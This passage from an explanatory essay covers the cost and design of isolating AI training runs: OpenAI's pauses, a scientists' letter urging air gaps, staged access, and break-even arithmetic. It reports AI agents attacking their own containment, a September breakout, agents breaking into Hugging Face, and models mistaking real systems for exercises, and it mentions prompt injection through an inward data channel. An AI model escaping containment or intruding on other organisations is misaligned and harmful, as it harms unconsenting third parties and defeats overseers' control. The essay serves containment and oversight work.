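OpenAI has published more about the burden of isolation than any other developer, though it has never given a dollar figure. In August 2026, it reported that its stricter security standards had required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its leading research. The delays included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security.

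OpenAI explained in September that the pause did not halt all research. The company moved safety and alignment research to the secured environments first, which suggests that the restrictions had been delaying safety work as well as other work. People can easily overlook this when they treat isolation as a trade-off between safety and profit.

OpenAI stopped its leading training runs again after the September incident and resumed them on 1 October, 11 days after the breakout. According to InfoCom, it later acknowledged that the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

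Much of this delay came from isolating too late. OpenAI already had thousands of researchers working in environments that it then had to rebuild, and it paused the September runs because its isolation had failed. A company that builds its isolation before the first run still needs equipment and preparation, but it doesn't have to stop work already under way. OpenAI's delays are therefore a poor guide to how much isolation normally slows work.

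Testing is a cost that continues. OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in attacking its isolation, according to TechCentral.ie. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million:

300,000 × $10 = $3,000,000

OpenAI has since set aside substantial computing power for continuous attacks of this kind. Others benefit from some of this work, because OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel and several widely used open-source programs for isolating software.

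A figure of 20% often comes up in discussions of these costs. It is OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing power needed for monitoring, and people have misread it in two ways. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20% of its budget, chips or researchers to safety. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for running the models that it watches. If those models accounted for a quarter of a company's computing, monitoring them would increase the total by 5%:

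0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

A company needs monitoring with or without a network connection, and would probably need more with one, so attributing the 20% to isolation is also a misreading.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its models have lost by training without the live web. OpenAI says they don't need it, but the company has an interest in saying so and hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without live web access. OpenAI also says that "most evaluation" can happen offline, which implies that some can't.

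### Steven Adler's objection

OpenAI kept some outside connections, so it faces the drawbacks of network isolation rather than those of an air gap. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, has argued that an air gap would disrupt a large developer much more, because its research teams would in effect have to move to the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He spoke to Fortune before OpenAI announced its offline training in October, and both InfoCom and *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* relay his remarks. He also doubted that the security gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

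An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI also wrote on X in September that training draws on many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments. Nearly every post the engineer wrote attracted five to ten comments asking why OpenAI didn't simply disconnect its models. The engineer thought the comments showed that the public understood little about training, but still considered the problem solvable.

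A 2024 paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, had already rated isolation as strong but hard to scale. The engineer's description helps explain why. Two machines in a locked room need one import drive, but thousands of researchers who change their software every day would need many, and somebody would have to check each one. The researchers would also lose any outside programming tool, including AI tools from other companies, whose maker refused to install a copy inside the isolated network.

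Adler is right about the burden, but a developer could avoid moving everyone to Iowa by extending a closed network from the data centre to a few guarded offices in the cities where its researchers live. No machine on this network would connect to the internet. Each office would become part of the boundary, with its own doors, sockets and keyholders. The line between the sites would need strong encryption because it would run through places the developer doesn't control. This would be expensive, though probably less so than relocating whole research teams.

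His second point, about acting alone, depends on what competitors do. In August, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which was speeding up. A company that isolates its models bears all the disadvantages, while everyone connected to the internet shares the benefit. If a less careful competitor takes its customers, the public may end up less protected than before.

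Common rules would reduce this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared safety standards, partly so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind. They left open how to enforce the standards and what role governments should play, according to InfoCom.

None of these reasons for relaxing the precautions applies to the power company. Its engineers already work in the building, its run uses only two machines, and no competitor will overtake it if a repair takes until the afternoon.

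### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The best-known call for air gaps is an open letter that AI and cybersecurity researchers published in October 2026 in response to that year's incidents. It concerns cyber-capable models, which can find and exploit software flaws. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed it.

Reported signature counts for the letter vary widely because the list kept growing. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 when the letter appeared. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reported 406 on 14 October, and InfoCom reported 499 on 19 October.

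dpa-AFX quotes the three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt highly reliable containment, and should "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models".
2. Governments and experts should help to set up an international body. It would standardise safer methods that, unlike air gaps, allow a model some outside access, and it would keep a record of containment failures.
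3. Organisations must report such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The signatories therefore want air gaps as a starting point, until someone works out how to connect these models safely. They recognise that some models will stay connected, and for these they want developers to weigh each permission against how hard it still is to predict what a model will do with it.

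The strongest reason to keep models offline by default is that whoever wants a connection must justify it. Under the opposite default, a model stays online until somebody shows that it is dangerous, and several times in 2026 the evidence was a break-in at another organisation.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of AI, did not sign the letter. He sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures that do not in themselves show that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to a Reuters report cited by Arab48. The signatories would accept much of what he says about engineering, since they too blame poor security practice for some of the breaches. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, told the broadcaster ABC that basic measures such as disconnecting the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions could have prevented some of them. Both views give a team reason to disconnect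 a test server, so it doesn't need to settle first whether AI could wipe out humanity.

The scope of the letter is harder to defend. Its first recommendation covers deployment as well as development and testing, and as quoted it sets no threshold for how capable a model must be. Customers who reach a model over the internet can't use it if it is air-gapped. Read strictly, the recommendation could take many popular programming assistants offline, because a model that is good at fixing software is often good at finding its flaws. The words "initially default" allow exceptions, but the signatories do not specify who would grant them. The recommendation is much easier to accept for top-tier runs, since the team has only a single run to isolate and Protocol 7 already requires isolation.

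How long "initially" lasts also depends on the proposed body, which doesn't exist. If governments take ten years to create it, either the temporary default lasts ten years or developers abandon that default long before then. The letter has no legal force, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation. Walsh compares the idea to aviation, where the whole industry learns from each accident, and argues that countries could share reports without adopting identical regulations. Report sharing could start before anyone agrees on standards for connecting models.

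### How OpenAI and Anthropic widen access

OpenAI also starts with isolation but decides for itself when to loosen it. While a model is in training and OpenAI is less certain of its alignment, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Employees then use the model for practical work, and later the public does. As access widens, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. It requires a safety review before each new stage.

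There is a good argument for loosening isolation in stages. A model that can never affect anything outside its isolated environment is of little use to most customers, and the only way to learn how it behaves with more access is to give it some. Expanding access gradually should limit the consequences of an early mistake. The reviews can also delay a release, as OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

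The weak point is that the evidence always comes from the previous stage. An agent that behaves well on saved web pages may behave differently on the live web, where it encounters people, passwords and instructions that nobody chose for it. Offline training could even teach a model to be less careful with real websites, because nothing it does in training affects one. In Anthropic's incidents, the model mistook real systems for part of an exercise. No published evidence shows that offline training makes this mistake more common, but developers should test for it before they connect a model trained entirely offline.

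OpenAI plans to keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that it has not explained what would qualify. Without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI later reconnects because its safeguards have improved or because it is under pressure to catch up with a competitor.

Anthropic has also restricted live access. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, while InfoCom describes limits on Anthropic's newest models more generally. If the limits cover only evaluations, the models might still be online during training. Neither outlet reports an air gap or explains when Anthropic would lift the limits. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but it says the decision was independent of any security incident, so the delay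 shouldn't be attributed to isolation.

### Opening one channel and closing it again

A team with a single run can describe the access in question much more specifically than "broader internet access". Suppose the breaker agent has corrected the time delays on the copy but can't tell whether the breakers in the field meet the response times listed in their manual. It reports that it needs access to the grid. The operator should pause the run while the company works through five steps.

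1. Name the access needed. The agent doesn't need the grid. It needs the response times of the breakers it is working on. The company should write down which data these are, which machine holds them, which way they have to travel and for how long.
2. Try the substitute. An engineer copies last month's response times onto a new import drive, and a second person checks it. In most cases this will be enough. If it isn't, the company should record why, because "it would be quicker" is not a reason to open a connection.
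3. Open one channel for a limited time. If the agent really does need live readings, the company could install a second data diode, this one pointing inwards, for one hour. Both approvers must agree first, and the engineer adds the diode to the inventory.
4. Test it. Before the agent resumes, a tester with the agent's rights tries to send something out through the new channel. The tester also repeats the old connection tests, because whoever installed the diode may have disturbed something else.
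5. Close it. After an hour, the engineer unplugs the fibre, and somebody who didn't install it confirms that it has gone. An auditor compares the data that arrived with the data the company expected. If the agent needs more readings the next night, the company starts again from the first step.

The direction of a channel matters more than how long it stays open. A one-hour limit doesn't prevent a leak, since sending a password takes a fraction of a second. The limit is still useful because people can watch one hour much more closely than nine. The agent makes about 360 requests in an hour, and an engineer could read every one afterwards.

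For the same reason, a team that needs more access should add the least dangerous kind first. Recorded data on a drive come first, followed by live data that can only flow inwards. Letting the agent send anything out is a much bigger step, and letting it change a live system is bigger still. Even an inward channel could carry a prompt injection, but response times are just numbers, so the receiving machine can reject anything that isn't a number.

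Protocol 7 allows less than this procedure. It requires full isolation from production systems, and on a strict reading a live feed from the real grid breaks that rule, even if data flow only inwards. A company that wants to comply must stop at the second step. If it goes further, it should record the departure from the protocol, who agreed to it and why. It should not lower the run's threat level to make the connection permissible, because a wrong breaker setting would do just as much damage if the run were classified as Level 3.

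Temporary channels tend to become permanent once they have worked a few times. If the company opens this one on 30 nights without trouble, somebody will suggest leaving it in place. But 30 clean nights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of clean attempts). The company also won't have tested a channel that stays open all night.

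### When isolation is worth its price

A company that is free to choose can compare the price of isolation with the loss it prevents. Suppose isolating a run costs $200,000 in equipment, staff and delay, and cuts the chance of a serious breach from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The reduction is:

0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009

Isolation breaks even when the loss from a breach, multiplied by this reduction, equals its cost:

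$200,000 / 0.0009 ≈ $222 million

Isolation saves more than it costs, on average, if a breach would cost more than about $222 million. A long power cut across a large city could cost that much, but a ruined copy of a server certainly wouldn't.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Chance of a breach without isolation | Chance with isolation | Isolation pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
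| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $22 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $222 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | $200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $2.2 billion |

Perfect isolation would lower the break-even point only from $222 million to $200 million. The chance of a breach without isolation is the estimate that matters most, because changing it by a factor of ten changes the break-even point by the same factor.

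The cost per run is easier to pin down. If the company spends $200,000 on equipment that lasts for 20 similar runs, each run costs $10,000, and the break-even loss falls to about $11 million:

$10,000 / 0.0009 ≈ $11 million

A single total can also hide a bad purchase. Imagine that $20,000 of the $200,000 goes on a firewall that cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the other $180,000 on further measures that cut it to 1 in 10,000. The firewall is worthwhile if a breach would cost more than $25 million. The further measures are worthwhile only above $1.8 billion:

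$20,000 / 0.0008 = $25 million

$180,000 / 0.0001 = $1.8 billion

The company should price each layer separately and start with those that reduce the most risk for the money. For the breaker repair, unplugging the cable would be near the top, since it costs almost nothing and removes every route that depends on it.

### Why the probabilities are the weak part

The power company can get quotes for the equipment and reasonably estimate the cost of a power cut, but it has no comparable way to find out that the chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000.

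The company would need about 3,000 clean runs to show by experience that the chance without isolation is below 1 in 1,000, which would take more than eight years at one run a night. These would have to be connected top-tier runs, so the company would spend those years taking the risk it was trying to measure. Confirming 1 in 10,000 for isolated runs would take about 30,000 nights, or 82 years, and the company would have replaced both the model and the breakers long before then.

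Other people's records can't make up for the missing data, because their breach rates don't carry over to a different model or task. An agent may also search its isolation for a way out, which makes past rates even less useful.

The company can avoid some of this difficulty by working backwards from the loss. If a power cut would cost $50 million, isolation at $200,000 pays when it reduces the chance of a breach by more than 0.4%:

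$200,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.004

That is 1 in 250, so the engineers only have to guess whether the reduction is larger or smaller than that, which is easier than choosing a number from scratch. They should answer separately before comparing answers, as the two approvers do. If one says 1 in 20 and another says 1 in 5,000, the disagreement is useful because they can ask each other which route they had in mind.

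The loss should include harm to people outside the company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face bore some of the harm from an experiment it hadn't agreed to. A power company that counts only its own repairs and lost sales will decide isolation isn't worth it more often than its customers would.

Average cost also understates how much the worst outcomes matter. A company might reasonably accept a small chance of losing $200,000, but a loss that would bankrupt it or leave a hospital without power deserves more weight. When the engineers' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, they should isolate the run. If isolation proves unnecessary, the company has lost $200,000 and perhaps a few days, but it still has the equipment for the next run.
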